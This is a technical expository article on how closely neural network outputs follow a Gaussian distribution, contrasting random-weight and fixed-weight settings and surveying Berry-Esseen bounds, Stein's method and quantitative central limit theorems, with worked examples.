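# Gaussian approximation of neural networks: random weights versus random inputs to a fixed network

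## Two distributions defined by one neural network

Gaussian approximation of neural networks is the study of how closely a network's output follows a Gaussian, or normal, distribution. The randomness in the output can come from the weights or from the inputs. The weights are random at the start of training, when they are initialized with random numbers. When people use a finished model, the weights are fixed and the inputs vary. Central limit theorems exist for both cases, and an explicit upper limit on the distance to a Gaussian (a Gaussian approximation bound, or quantitative central limit theorem) can look nearly the same in either. The bounds still describe different distributions, and most published ones are for random weights.

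### One function of weights and input

The simplest kind of network, the multilayer perceptron, works in layers. Each unit in a layer receives a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, its pre-activation, and applies a fixed non-linear function φ to it. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the number n of units in a hidden layer is its width. With one hidden layer and one output number, the whole network is

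M(θ, x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x).

Here x is the input, a list of d numbers, and wᵢ is the list of weights into hidden unit i, so wᵢ·x is that unit's weighted sum. The weight from the unit to the output is aᵢ, and θ stands for all the weights together. A deeper network applies more rounds of sums and non-linear functions, but it is still a function M(θ, x) of weights and input.

When x is fixed and θ is drawn at random, M(θ, x) has a random-weight distribution, one for each input. If instead θ is fixed and x is drawn at random, M(θ, x) has a fixed-weight distribution, one for each network and choice of input distribution. The two can be very different, as a degenerate case shows. Suppose the output is a single weight b for every input, and b is drawn from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1). The random-weight distribution is then exactly Gaussian at every input, but the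 fixed-weight distribution is concentrated at a single point. For example, if the drawn value of b is 1.7, the network outputs 1.7 for every input.

Physicists call a variable quenched if it stays fixed, like the impurities in a metal after fast cooling, and annealed if the calculation averages over it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls an average over inputs for one particular network a quenched average, and an average over the choice of weights an annealed one. The terms can be confusing because either the inputs or the weights can be the quenched variable. *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians* (Winer and Hanin, 2025) describes most earlier theory as quenching the training data and annealing the weights, and then does the opposite. "Quenched inputs" therefore refers to the random-weight setting,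 and "quenched weights" to the fixed-weight one.

Winer and Hanin also distinguish three averages that are easy to confuse. A disorder average is over the weights. A Gaussian average is over inputs from a standard Gaussian, with the weights held fixed. A thermodynamic average is also over inputs, but it counts inputs more heavily when the output is large and negative, because Winer and Hanin want to know what such inputs look like. The mean of a fixed-weight distribution with Gaussian inputs is a Gaussian average.

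The question "how often will this model do X on inputs of this kind?" concerns a network whose weights are fixed and whose input varies. A random-weight probability is instead the fraction of freshly drawn networks that would do X if all were given the same input. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on predicting a network's behavior from its weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), written by an ARC researcher, describes the group's plan as treating "how often will the model cause catastrophe" as an estimation problem. ARC's *Competing with sampling* writes the same quantity as the expectation of C(M(x)). If C is 1 for outputs that count as X and 0 for all others, this expectation is the frequency of X for the given model M. Wu and colleagues, also at ARC, call the distinction between the two distributions critical.

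One can estimate how often a model shows a common behavior by running it on many inputs and counting. Hilton (2025) argued in *Low probability estimation* that the failures of most concern may be too rare for random sampling to find, but still matter because they can become much more likely when the inputs change. With a good Gaussian approximation to the fixed-weight distribution, one could instead compute the mean and variance of the output over inputs, then use the Gaussian to estimate how often the output passes a threshold, to within the error bound.

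Answering the question also requires defining "inputs of this kind". Most of the mathematics uses standard Gaussian inputs because they simplify the calculations. Real users' inputs follow a distribution that nobody can write down and that is known only through examples.

### The central limit theorem with an error bound

Let X₁, X₂, … be independent random variables with the same distribution, mean 0 and variance 1, and let W = (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/√n. By the classical central limit theorem, for every t, the probability that W is at most t approaches Φ(t), the probability that a standard Gaussian Z is at most t, as n grows. The theorem does not determine how large n must be for a given accuracy.

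The Berry-Esseen theorem does. If the third absolute moment E|X₁|³ is finite, then for every n and every t

|P(W ≤ t) − Φ(t)| ≤ C · E|X₁|³ / √n,

with one constant C for all distributions. Shevtsova (2013), in *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen inequality*, showed that C = 0.4690 is enough. It cannot go below about 0.4097, by a lower bound of Esseen's from 1956 which *The Berry–Esseen constant*, an online table of known results, lists, so there is not much left to gain in the worst case. For a sum of 1,000 fair coin flips worth +1 or −1 each, E|X₁|³ is 1 and the bound is 0.015. The true error is about 0.013.

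The terms need not have the same distribution. In *Two Friendly Proofs of the Berry-Esseen Theorem*, Vershynin (2026) proves the version for independent mean-zero terms X₁, …, Xₙ whose variances add up to 1. The error is at most a constant times the sum of the E|Xₖ|³, and Shevtsova's constant for this general case is 0.5583. The terms must be independent, and if a few of them make up most of the sum, the third moments will not be small.

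The left side of the inequality, maximized over t, is the Kolmogorov distance between W and Z, the largest difference between their probabilities of exceeding the same threshold. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (Ross, 2011) defines this distance and two other common ones, each as the largest value of |E h(W) − E h(Z)| over a chosen family of test functions h.

For the Kolmogorov distance, the test functions are steps equal to 1 up to some t and 0 beyond it. For the total variation distance, they are the indicators of arbitrary events, so the distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities of the same event. The Wasserstein-1 distance uses every function whose slope nowhere exceeds 1. It equals the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the other two distances, it is therefore in the units of the output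 and doubles when the output is doubled.

Total variation distance is never smaller than Kolmogorov distance, and it can be 1 even when Kolmogorov distance is tiny. For example, the sum of n coin flips takes only finitely many values, and a Gaussian variable hits those values with probability zero, so the total variation distance between them is 1 for every n. A Wasserstein bound does give a Kolmogorov bound, but a weaker one. Ross shows that the Kolmogorov distance to a standard Gaussian is at most (2/π)^(1/4), or about 0.89, times the square root of the Wasserstein distance, so a Wasserstein bound of 0.01 guarantees only that the Kolmogorov distance is at most about 0.09. Kolmogorov distance is the better choice for questions about how often an output passes a threshold, but Wasserstein bounds are usually easier to prove.

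### Where independence is lost

With random weights and a fixed input, a network with one hidden layer fits the classical theorem almost without work. The terms of the output are aᵢφ(wᵢ·x). The input x is a constant, each unit has its own independently drawn weights, and so the terms are independent and have the same distribution. *Quantum neural networks form Gaussian processes* (2023) gives this argument in its review of the ordinary case: scale the output weights by 1/√n, let n grow, and the output becomes Gaussian. The same paper then meets a quantum version in which the random quantities are entries of one random matrix and depend on each other, and there the plain central limit theorem is no longer available. So random weights alone are not enough, and the independence of the draws does the work. Deep networks with random weights need further argument, which *Quantitative CLTs in Deep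 Neural Networks* (2023) supplies *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (2023)

, with explicit rates.

When the weights are fixed and the input is random, every term aᵢφ(wᵢ·x) in the sum is a function of the same x, so the terms are generally dependent. For example, two units with equal weight vectors always have equal values, and the values of two units whose weight vectors point in similar directions rise and fall together. The terms are independent in the special case where x is standard Gaussian and the weight vectors are orthogonal, because the pre-activations are then uncorrelated and jointly Gaussian. The Berry-Esseen theorem applies again in that case, but trained weight vectors need not be orthogonal, and real inputs are not Gaussian.

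Independence is lost only at the non-linear function. A single pre-activation w·x is a sum of d terms, which are independent if the components of x are independent.

### Stein's method

Most textbook proofs of the central limit theorem use Fourier analysis and turn the transform of a sum into a product, a step that requires independence. In the 1960s the statistician Charles Stein found another approach, which he published in 1972 in a paper on sums of dependent variables (Chen 2021, *Stein's method of normal approximation*).

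It starts from an identity. If Z is a standard Gaussian and f is a smooth function that does not grow too fast, then

E[f′(Z)] = E[Z f(Z)].

The identity follows from one integration by parts, because the Gaussian density p satisfies p′(z) = −z p(z). Conversely, a variable that satisfies the identity for all such f is a standard Gaussian. So if E[f′(W)] and E[W f(W)] are nearly equal for enough functions f, we expect W to be nearly Gaussian.

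To make "nearly" precise, pick a test function h from one of the families above and solve Stein's equation for f:

f′(w) − w f(w) = h(w) − E h(Z).

Put W in place of w and take expectations, and the right side becomes E h(W) − E h(Z), exactly the difference that the distances measure. The equation has one bounded solution,

f(w) = exp(w²/2) · ∫ (h(t) − E h(Z)) exp(−t²/2) dt,

with the integral running from −∞ to w. When h has slope at most 1, Ross gives the bounds |f| ≤ 2, |f′| ≤ √(2/π) and |f″| ≤ 2. The Wasserstein distance from W to a Gaussian is therefore at most the largest value of

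|E[f′(W) − W f(W)]|

over functions f within those bounds. The Gaussian has dropped out of the problem, and what remains to control is an average that involves W alone. Nothing so far has assumed that W is a sum, let alone a sum of independent terms.

For independent terms the rest is short. Let W = X₁ + … + Xₙ, with means 0 and variances σₖ² that add up to 1, and let Wₖ be the sum without Xₖ. Expand f around Wₖ:

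E[Xₖ f(W)] ≈ E[Xₖ f(Wₖ)] + E[Xₖ² f′(Wₖ)].

Since Xₖ is independent of Wₖ and has mean 0, the first expectation on the right is zero. Independence also lets us factor the other expectation into σₖ² E[f′(Wₖ)], which is close to σₖ² E[f′(W)] because removing one small term barely changes the sum. Summing over k shows that E[W f(W)] is close to E[f′(W)]. The errors involve f″ and the third moments. Chen's version of the calculation bounds the Wasserstein distance by 3 times the sum of the E|Xₖ|³, and Larry Goldstein later reduced the constant to 1.

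Kolmogorov distance is harder to bound because a step function h gives f′ a jump. Vershynin, following an argument by Erwin Bolthausen, replaces the step with a ramp of width ε. Then f″ exists but can be as large as about 1/ε on the ramp, so we need to bound the probability that the sum of the other n − 1 terms lands there. That probability is at most the Gaussian probability plus twice the Kolmogorov error for n − 1 terms, so induction on n finishes the proof. This argument also uses independence, because the remaining n − 1 terms must form a sum of the same kind.

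For a network with fixed weights, Xₖ is unit k's contribution minus its mean over inputs. The rest of the sum, Wₖ, depends on the same x, so it is not independent of Xₖ. As a result, E[Xₖ f(Wₖ)] need not be zero, and E[Xₖ² f′(Wₖ)] need not factor into E[Xₖ²] E[f′(Wₖ)]. The resulting errors can be small for each of the n units but still add up to a non-negligible total.

### An example with exact numbers

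One network is simple enough to work out completely. Let φ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, which has mean 0 and variance 1 when z is a standard Gaussian, let every output weight be 1/√n, and let each wᵢ have length 1. The output is

g(x) = n^(−1/2) · Σ (zᵢ² − 1)/√2, with zᵢ = wᵢ·x,

and the input x is a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. A convenient measure of departure from a Gaussian is skewness, the third central moment divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for any symmetric distribution, Gaussians included. It also has a direct meaning in Stein's terms: if W has mean 0 and variance 1 and f(w) = w², then E[f′(W) − W f(W)] = −E[W³], which is minus the skewness. (This f is too large to meet Ross's bounds, so a skewness does not convert directly into a Wasserstein distance.)

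Let S be the n × n matrix of inner products wᵢ·wⱼ, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. The pre-activations are jointly Gaussian with covariance matrix S, so Σzᵢ² has the same distribution as Σλⱼξⱼ², where the ξⱼ are independent standard Gaussians. The eigenvalues add up to n, because every diagonal entry of S is 1, and hence g has the distribution of (2n)^(−1/2) · Σλⱼ(ξⱼ² − 1). Each ξⱼ² − 1 has variance 2 and third moment 8. Write tr for the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Then the variance of g over inputs is tr(S²)/n, and

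skewness = √8 · tr(S³) / tr(S²)^(3/2).

For width n = 1,000 this gives the following values. In the rows with random directions, the traces are averages over the draw.

| Weight vectors | tr(S²) | tr(S³) | Skewness over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| Random directions, d = 1,000 | 1,999 | 4,994 | 0.16 |
| Random directions, d = 10 | 100,900 | 10,270,720 | 0.91 |
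| Every pair with inner product 0.1 | 10,990 | 1,027,972 | 2.52 |
| All equal | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 2.83 |

In the random-weight distribution, the input is fixed with squared length d, and every entry of every wᵢ is drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance 1/d, so the weight vectors have length close to 1. The zᵢ are then independent standard Gaussians, and the skewness is √(8/n), or 0.09. The skewness is the same for every nonzero input because changing the input's length changes only the mean and variance of g. The Berry-Esseen bound with Shevtsova's constant shows that this distribution is within 0.046 of a Gaussian in Kolmogorov distance, and the actual distance is about 0.006. For a network of the same shape with all its weight vectors equal, the distance is 0.24. After rescaling to variance 1, that network's output never falls below −0.71, where a Gaussian has 24% of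 its probability, and increasing the width does not change this.

The Gaussian approximation can fail even when the weight vectors are not equal. If every pair has an inner product of 0.1, any two terms of the sum have a correlation of only 0.01. But because the inner products are all positive, S has one eigenvalue of 100.9 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.9, so a single squared Gaussian accounts for about 93% of the variance of the output. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have inner products around 0.03 in size, which is not much smaller, but their signs vary and they mostly cancel in tr(S³).

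Even with those random directions, the zᵢ² rise and fall together, because they all depend on the length of x, which differs from one input to the next. This raises the variance over inputs to about 2, compared with a random-weight variance of 1 at an input of squared length d. When d = 10, this effect dominates. S has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and the skewness is at least √8 divided by the square root of their number, so no choice of weights brings it below 0.89. The random-weight skewness at the same width is still 0.09.

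A random draw in 1,000 dimensions will practically never produce weight vectors with every inner product at 0.1, but such rare cases can still matter. *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* explains why for a single linear unit with independent input components. The central limit theorem holds there for typical weights, and the exceptions make up a vanishing share of all weight vectors as the dimension grows. The weight vectors that classify a given set of examples correctly also make up a vanishing share, so the two sets could overlap. According to the paper, they probably don't overlap in a way that causes trouble, but this would be difficult to prove.

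## Theorems for random weights at a fixed input

In a network with more than one hidden layer, the terms of the output depend on each other even when the weights are random, because all units in the second hidden layer receive the same random numbers from the first. The proofs handle this dependence by finding the distribution of the output conditional on every layer except the last.

### A Gaussian with a random variance

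Take a network with one output and L hidden layers of width n, and fix the input x. Draw every weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ω/m, where m is the number of units in the layer below. Each unit also adds to its weighted sum a bias drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance β. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the pre-activations in the last hidden layer.

Suppose we know all the weights and biases except those of the output unit. The values φ(zⱼ) are then fixed numbers, and the output F = b + a₁φ(z₁) + … + aₙφ(zₙ) is a sum of independent Gaussians with fixed coefficients. So at any width F is exactly Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance

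A = β + (ω/n) · (φ(z₁)² + … + φ(zₙ)²).

A is random because it depends on the weights in the earlier layers. Over all the weights, F has the distribution of √A · Z, where Z is a standard Gaussian independent of A. If A were constant, F would be exactly Gaussian. When A varies, F is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian with the same overall variance. Its fourth cumulant, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a Gaussian, is 3Var(A).

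With one hidden layer the zⱼ are independent, so Var(A) = ω² Var(φ(z₁)²)/n. For a deeper network, let A′ be the same quantity one layer down, so that the zⱼ are independent Gaussians with variance A′ once we know the layers below. The variance of A splits into two parts:

Var(A) = E[Var(A | A′)] + Var(E[A | A′]).

The first part is of order 1/n because A is an average over n units that are independent given A′. The second part is the fluctuation in A caused by fluctuations in A′, which is also of order 1/n by induction on the layers. *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* takes the rigorous version from earlier work by Boris Hanin, who showed that the moments of such layer averages shrink with n as if the units were independent.

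F is within about 1/n of a Gaussian, even though A has variance of order 1/n and so typically differs from its mean by about 1/√n. To see why, let σ² be the mean of A, take a smooth test function h, and write H(A) for the average of h(√A · Z) over Z. If we expand H around σ², the linear term is proportional to A − σ², which averages to zero. The leading error is then ½H″(σ²)Var(A), which is of order 1/n.

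Total variation distance uses test functions that are not smooth, and there *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* gets the same gain by solving Stein's equation twice. Rescale so that σ² = 1. Since F is Gaussian given A, we have E[F f(F)] = E[A f′(F)], and hence

E[f′(F) − F f(F)] = E[f′(F)(1 − A)].

For total variation, |f′| is at most 2, so this is at most 2E|1 − A|, which is only of order 1/√n. But 1 − A has mean zero, so subtracting a constant from f′(F) changes nothing. Replace f′ by any function g with |g| ≤ 1, subtract E g(Z), and let k solve Stein's equation for g. The same identity then gives

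E[g(F)(1 − A)] = E[k′(F)(1 − A)²],

and |k′| is at most 4, so the right side is at most 4Var(A). Undoing the rescaling gives a total variation distance of at most 8Var(A)/σ⁴ and a Wasserstein-1 distance of at most 4Var(A)/σ³.

Taking the cosine as a test function shows that the rate cannot be improved. The mean of cos(F) is E[exp(−A/2)], while a Gaussian with the same variance gives exp(−σ²/2). Because the exponential is convex, the first value is larger whenever A varies, by about exp(−σ²/2)Var(A)/8.

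Suppose again that φ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, with one hidden layer and no biases. When every output weight was 1/√n, the random-weight distribution at width 1,000 was about 0.006 from a Gaussian in Kolmogorov distance, mostly because of its skewness. If the output weights are instead drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/n, the output distribution is symmetric about zero, so its skewness vanishes, and Var(A) is 14/n. At width 1,000 the bound on total variation is 0.11. The expansion above gives a total variation distance near 0.0025 and a Kolmogorov distance near 0.001, so the bound has the right rate but is about 46 times too large.

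### One output, several inputs and the whole function

The main theorem of *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* for a single output bounds both distances by C/n. The weights and biases are random and Gaussian. The input, the depth and φ are fixed, and the hidden widths all grow in proportion to n. Nearly every φ in practical use qualifies, including smooth functions such as tanh and the piecewise linear ReLU, max(0, z). The approximating Gaussian has the variance of an infinitely wide network, which one can compute layer by layer:

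K₁ = β + ω|x|²/d, and then Kₗ₊₁ = β + ω E[φ(√Kₗ · Z)²].

This variance must be positive. It differs from the true variance at width n by an amount of order 1/n, so using it does not worsen the rate. The theorem also covers derivatives of the output with respect to the input. The same C works for all inputs whose mean squared entry lies between two fixed positive numbers. In particular, the probability that a random network's output at x exceeds a threshold is within C/n of the Gaussian probability.

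This treats each input separately. When the same random network runs on several fixed inputs, the outputs are correlated, and A becomes a random covariance matrix. The paper measures the joint error in convex distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same convex set. Its bound is of order n^(−1/2), provided the limiting covariance matrices are invertible. For M inputs and one output, the constant grows at most like M^(65/24), where the exponent is a by-product of the proof. With the other constants set to 1, the bound falls below 1 only for widths above about 260,000 when M = 10, and above about 70 billion when M = 100.

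The paper conjectured that the true rate for several inputs is also 1/n but did not prove it, because solving Stein's equation twice has no known version in several dimensions. Dario Trevisan soon obtained 1/n in Wasserstein distances using optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. In 2025, Lucia Celli and Giovanni Peccati proved the same rate in total variation distance by bounding entropy. Convex distance is never larger than total variation distance, so their result confirms the conjecture. Both results also require the limiting covariance matrix to be invertible.

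One can also treat the network as a random function, with only the weights random, and compare it with a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For smooth φ, *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* shows that one can construct the two together so that the largest gap between them over a fixed ball of inputs has root mean square at most C·n^(−1/8). For ReLU, the paper proves the same rate for the root mean square of the gap over a sphere of inputs. Halving a bound with this rate takes 256 times the width. Earlier results for ReLU had slower rates and covered only one hidden layer. One had a logarithmic rate, and another had the exponent 3/(4d − 2), where d is the input dimension, so halving the bound when d = 10 takes about 6,500 times the width.

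### Earlier bounds and the size of their constants

Radford Neal proved in 1996 that a network with one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process as its width grows. In 2022, Andrea Basteri and Trevisan gave the first explicit bound for deep networks. It holds for Gaussian weights and any φ that is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded. They measured the error in Wasserstein-2 distance, which uses the root mean square of the distance moved, whereas Wasserstein-1 uses the average. Hidden layer i contributes an error proportional to 1/√nᵢ, where nᵢ is its width, multiplied by (s√ω)^(L−i), where s is the largest slope of φ. If s√ω is above 1, the contribution of the early layers grows exponentially with depth.

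In 2023, Bordino, Favaro and Fortini used a second-order Poincaré inequality to prove bounds of order 1/√n in Kolmogorov, total variation and Wasserstein-1 distance for networks with one hidden layer. Their result requires the activation φ to be twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU. Apollonio, De Canditiis and colleagues removed this condition in *Normal Approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* (2023). For a fixed input and random Gaussian weights, they bound the Kolmogorov distance by √Var(A)/σ² and the total variation distance by twice that. They get both bounds by solving Stein's equation once. For deep networks, they proved bounds of the same order in convex and Wasserstein-1 distance.

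These rates are slower than 1/n, but the constants are explicit. Apollonio and colleagues point out that one cannot compute a probability from a bound whose constant is unknown. They want to choose the variances at initialization so that the output at a training input is likely to start near its target. For this purpose, they tabulate their bounds for ReLU networks with four-dimensional inputs and one output. With β = ω = 1, one hidden layer and the zero input, the bound on total variation distance is 0.15 at width 100, 0.05 at width 1,000 and 0.01 at width 10,000.

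With three hidden layers the results are very different:

| Bias variance β | Weight constant ω | Input | Bound at width 10,000 | Bound at width 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 88.59 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | (10, 10, 10, 10) | 2,998.50 | 9.48 |

These numbers bound a difference between two probabilities, so any value above 1 gives no information. The values are small when ω is 0.01 because the output then consists almost entirely of its bias, which is Gaussian by assumption.

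The large values in the table come from the proof, not the networks. For ReLU we can calculate Var(A) directly. Each layer multiplies the variance below it by ω times an average of n independent squares, which has mean 1/2 and variance 5/(4n). With β = ω = 1, a fluctuation in A′ is therefore about half as large when it reaches A. The general argument of Apollonio and colleagues multiplies the error by about 6.9 per layer and the total by another 85 at the zero input. For three hidden layers and the zero input, the direct calculation gives σ² = 1.875 and Var(A) of about 4.6/n. With these values, the bound 8Var(A)/σ⁴ shows that the total variation distance at width 10,000 is at most about 0.001, compared with 88.59 in the table. For the input (10, 10, 10, 10) it is at most about 0.01. For a particular architecture, estimating Var(A) is therefore more useful than relying on a general formula.

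The same calculation shows how depth matters. In a ReLU network without biases and with ω = 2, a common choice that keeps the output variance the same at every depth,

Var(A)/σ⁴ = (1 + 5/n)^L − 1,

which is about 5L/n when L is much smaller than n. A network with 20 hidden layers of width 100 has a standardized fourth moment of about 8, while a Gaussian has 3. If depth and width grow together with L/n approaching a positive number, the limit is not Gaussian at all. For a fixed input it is a Gaussian multiplied by an independent log-normal variable, as Hanin had shown. The C/n theorem is consistent with this because it holds the depth fixed.

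### Weights that are not Gaussian

Many networks start from uniform weights, or from weights that take only two values. Given the earlier layers, the output is then a sum of independent terms aⱼφ(zⱼ) with known coefficients φ(zⱼ), which is not exactly Gaussian. A proof must first show that this sum is nearly Gaussian and then handle the random variance as before.

The extra step can worsen the rate by a factor of √n. If the weights have a skewed distribution, the third moment of the output given the earlier layers is proportional to n^(−3/2) · Σφ(zⱼ)³. For ReLU no term of this sum is negative, so the third moment is of order 1/√n. So no theorem covering all such weights can have a better rate than 1/√n. With Gaussian weights the third moment is zero, which is why a rate of 1/n was possible.

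Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proves a Gaussian approximation rate of n^(−1/2) in Kolmogorov and Wasserstein-1 distance, for a fixed input and any fixed depth. The weights are independent, identically distributed and otherwise general, and the biases are Gaussian with positive variance. (The abstract mentions total variation, but the theorem is for Kolmogorov distance.) For several fixed inputs, Celli proves the same rate in convex distance under further conditions on φ and on the covariance.

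All the constants are explicit, but the theorem for one input requires the weights to have a finite moment of order 5·2^(L+1), which is the 20th moment for one hidden layer and the 10,240th for ten. Bounded weights have all their moments, so this excludes only heavy-tailed distributions, but the constant also grows faster than exponentially with depth. Celli concludes that the output still becomes Gaussian if depth grows no faster than about the cube root of log₂ n. In Celli's example, L³ must be less than half of log₂ n. Taken literally, three hidden layers would need a width above 2⁵⁴. The example describes a limit, not a requirement for real networks, but it shows how little depth this method can handle. For bounded φ and suitable variances, or for ReLU with Gaussian weights, Celli gets much better dependence on depth.

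Balasubramanian and Ross (2026), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, make weaker assumptions. Their weights need only slightly more than four finite moments (three in the last layer), the widths can grow at any relative rates, and the limiting covariance matrix can be singular. They fix a finite set of inputs and bound the Wasserstein-1 distance between the joint distribution of the outputs and its Gaussian limit. But the rate gets much worse with depth. Even when all moments are finite, the exponent is close to (1/6)^L for L hidden layers. With three hidden layers it is 1/216, so halving the bound requires increasing the width by a factor of more than 10⁶⁴. Balasubramanian and Ross attribute most of this slowdown to their method, which first compares averages of smooth test functions and then converts the result to Wasserstein distance at every layer.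 They also warn that a rate of n^(−1/2) may not be achievable without further assumptions.

Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, start from a network with general weights and use Lindeberg's method, known from the classical central limit theorem, to replace them layer by layer with Gaussian weights of the same mean and variance. The first two orders of a Taylor expansion cancel, so the error from each replacement depends on third moments. If the classical estimate is applied directly to an inner layer, the error grows with the cube of the width of the layer above, which makes the bound useless. The proof avoids this by averaging over the Gaussian weights already placed in the higher layers, which makes the output a smoother function of the weights still to be replaced. Once all the weights are Gaussian, the earlier theorems apply.

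The following table compares the results for random weights, with one output, one fixed input and L hidden layers of equal width. Giovagnini and colleagues also require the first layer to have Gaussian weights, and the rates in the table are for networks with Gaussian biases.

| Source | Finite moments of the weights | Condition on φ | Distance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celli | order 5·2^(L+1) | Lipschitz | Kolmogorov, Wasserstein-1 | n^(−1/2) |
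| Balasubramanian and Ross | all orders, for this rate | Lipschitz | Wasserstein-1 | about n^(−(1/6)^L) |
| Giovagnini and colleagues | order 3 | bounded, with three bounded derivatives | total variation, Wasserstein-1 | n^(−1/2) |
| Giovagnini and colleagues | order 3 | bounded, with three bounded derivatives | Wasserstein-2 | n^(−1/8) |

The introduction of the last paper gives the Wasserstein-2 rate as about n^(−1/4), but the formula in its theorems gives n^(−1/8) for two or more hidden layers of equal width. The paper's total variation bound has the best combination of rate and moment condition in the table for a bounded, smooth φ such as tanh, but ReLU does not meet the bound's conditions.

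Mathematicians call this independence from the weight distribution universality, and it holds only under certain conditions. The biases must be Gaussian because each unit has only one, so no averaging can make it Gaussian. Weights with infinite variance can lead to a stable process, a heavy-tailed relative of the Gaussian process. The weights must also be independent. If all the weights leaving a unit share a random variance, the limit can be a mixture of Gaussian processes even when each weight has moderate tails. So we cannot assume that these theorems apply to trained weights, which depend on each other through the training data.

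### During training

The Gaussian approximation still holds during training in one regime, where the training data are fixed, the loss is squared error, the learning rate is small, and the width goes to infinity with the weight variances above. The network then behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the initial weights. The neural tangent kernel Θ, whose entry for two inputs is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights, controls the training. At infinite width, Θ is deterministic and constant during training.

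The Gaussian distribution follows from solving the linear equation for training. Let X be the training inputs, y their targets, and f₀ the network's output function before training. After training for a time t, in suitable units, the output at x is

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−tΘ(X, X))) (y − f₀(X)).

The only random quantities on the right are f₀(x) and f₀(X), which are jointly Gaussian at infinite width. Since fₜ(x) is a linear function of them plus a constant, it is also Gaussian, though its mean is generally no longer zero. As t grows, the outputs at the training inputs approach their targets and their variance goes to zero.

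At finite width, the initial outputs are only approximately Gaussian and the network is only approximately linear in its weights, so there are two errors to control. Andrea Agazzi and co-authors studied this problem in 2025 for networks with one hidden layer. According to Giovagnini and colleagues, that work shows that the quantitative convergence to a Gaussian process also holds for trained shallow networks. The initial weights are random, while the data, the input x and the training time are fixed, so the distribution describes the outputs at x of many networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights.

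*Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* notes that a network does not learn features from data if it stays close to its linear approximation, and that feature learning is one of the most important properties of practical networks. A Gaussian limit in this regime is therefore weak evidence about networks that do learn features.

### Networks that stay random after training

In a stochastic network, training sets a mean and a variance for each weight, and every evaluation draws new weights from the resulting Gaussians, so the output varies even at a fixed input. Such networks are common in PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the average error of a randomly drawn predictor. The bound depends on the average training error and on how far the trained weight distribution is from one chosen in advance. If the output is nearly Gaussian, its mean and variance approximately determine the average error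 at each input, so training can minimize the bound directly.

For one hidden layer, the Berry-Esseen theorem applies without any appeal to initialization. Fix the input and the trained means and variances, and let only the weights be random. The terms aᵢφ(wᵢ·x) are independent, although they no longer have the same distribution. With Shevtsova's constant for that case, the Kolmogorov distance of the output from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance is at most

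0.5583 · (ρ₁ + … + ρₙ)/s³,

where ρᵢ is the third absolute moment of term i after we subtract its mean, and s² is the variance of the output. If the terms are of similar size, this is of order 1/√n. A rate of 1/n is not available in general, because weights with nonzero means can make the output skewed. The bound is also poor if training has concentrated most of the variance in a few units.

In a deeper stochastic network, the output is still Gaussian given the earlier layers, but both its mean and its variance are random. If μⱼ is the trained mean of the output weight aⱼ, the random part of the output's mean is Σμⱼφ(zⱼ). The fluctuations of this sum need not shrink as the width grows, and training sets the μⱼ, so it can give more weight to units that rise and fall together. A proof that the output is nearly Gaussian must also show that this sum is nearly constant or nearly Gaussian, and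 the theorems for zero-mean weights do not provide that.

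## What random-weight theorems imply about a single network

The random-weight theorems average over networks at a fixed input, but a user has one network and many inputs. The theorems still give some information about that network, because an average over both weights and inputs does not depend on the order of averaging.

### Exchanging the order of averaging

Choose a set E of outputs, such as all outputs above a threshold. For a network with weights θ, let p(θ) be the probability that M(θ, x) lies in E when x is random. For an input x, let r(x) be the probability that M(θ, x) lies in E when θ is random. If we draw θ and x independently, the overall probability of an output in E is both the average of p over networks and the average of r over inputs, so

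E[p(θ)] = E[r(x)].

Random-weight theorems bound the right side. The C/n bound in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* uses the same C for all inputs whose lengths lie in a fixed range, so it also holds for an average over those inputs. If all inputs have the same length, the output has variance 1 over the weights, and E is the set of outputs above 4, then the average of p(θ) over networks is at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ + C/n, where 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds 4.

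Because p(θ) is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the share of networks with p(θ) ≥ t is at most E[p(θ)]/t. If we ignore C/n, at most 0.32% of random networks exceed 4 on 1% or more of their inputs. With C = 1 and a width of 10,000, this bound rises to 1.3%, most of which comes from C/n.

A theorem about one input at a time cannot give a better general bound than Markov's inequality. In the earlier example, the network's output is a single Gaussian weight b for every input. The output is exactly Gaussian over random weights, but p(θ) is 1 in the 0.0032% of networks with b above 4 and 0 in all the others, so Markov's inequality holds with equality at t = 1.

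The argument is also useful only for events whose average probability is close to 0 or 1. If E is the set of positive outputs, the average is 1/2. That could be because every network gives positive outputs on half of its inputs, or because half of the networks always give positive outputs and the rest never do.

### Comparing outputs at two inputs

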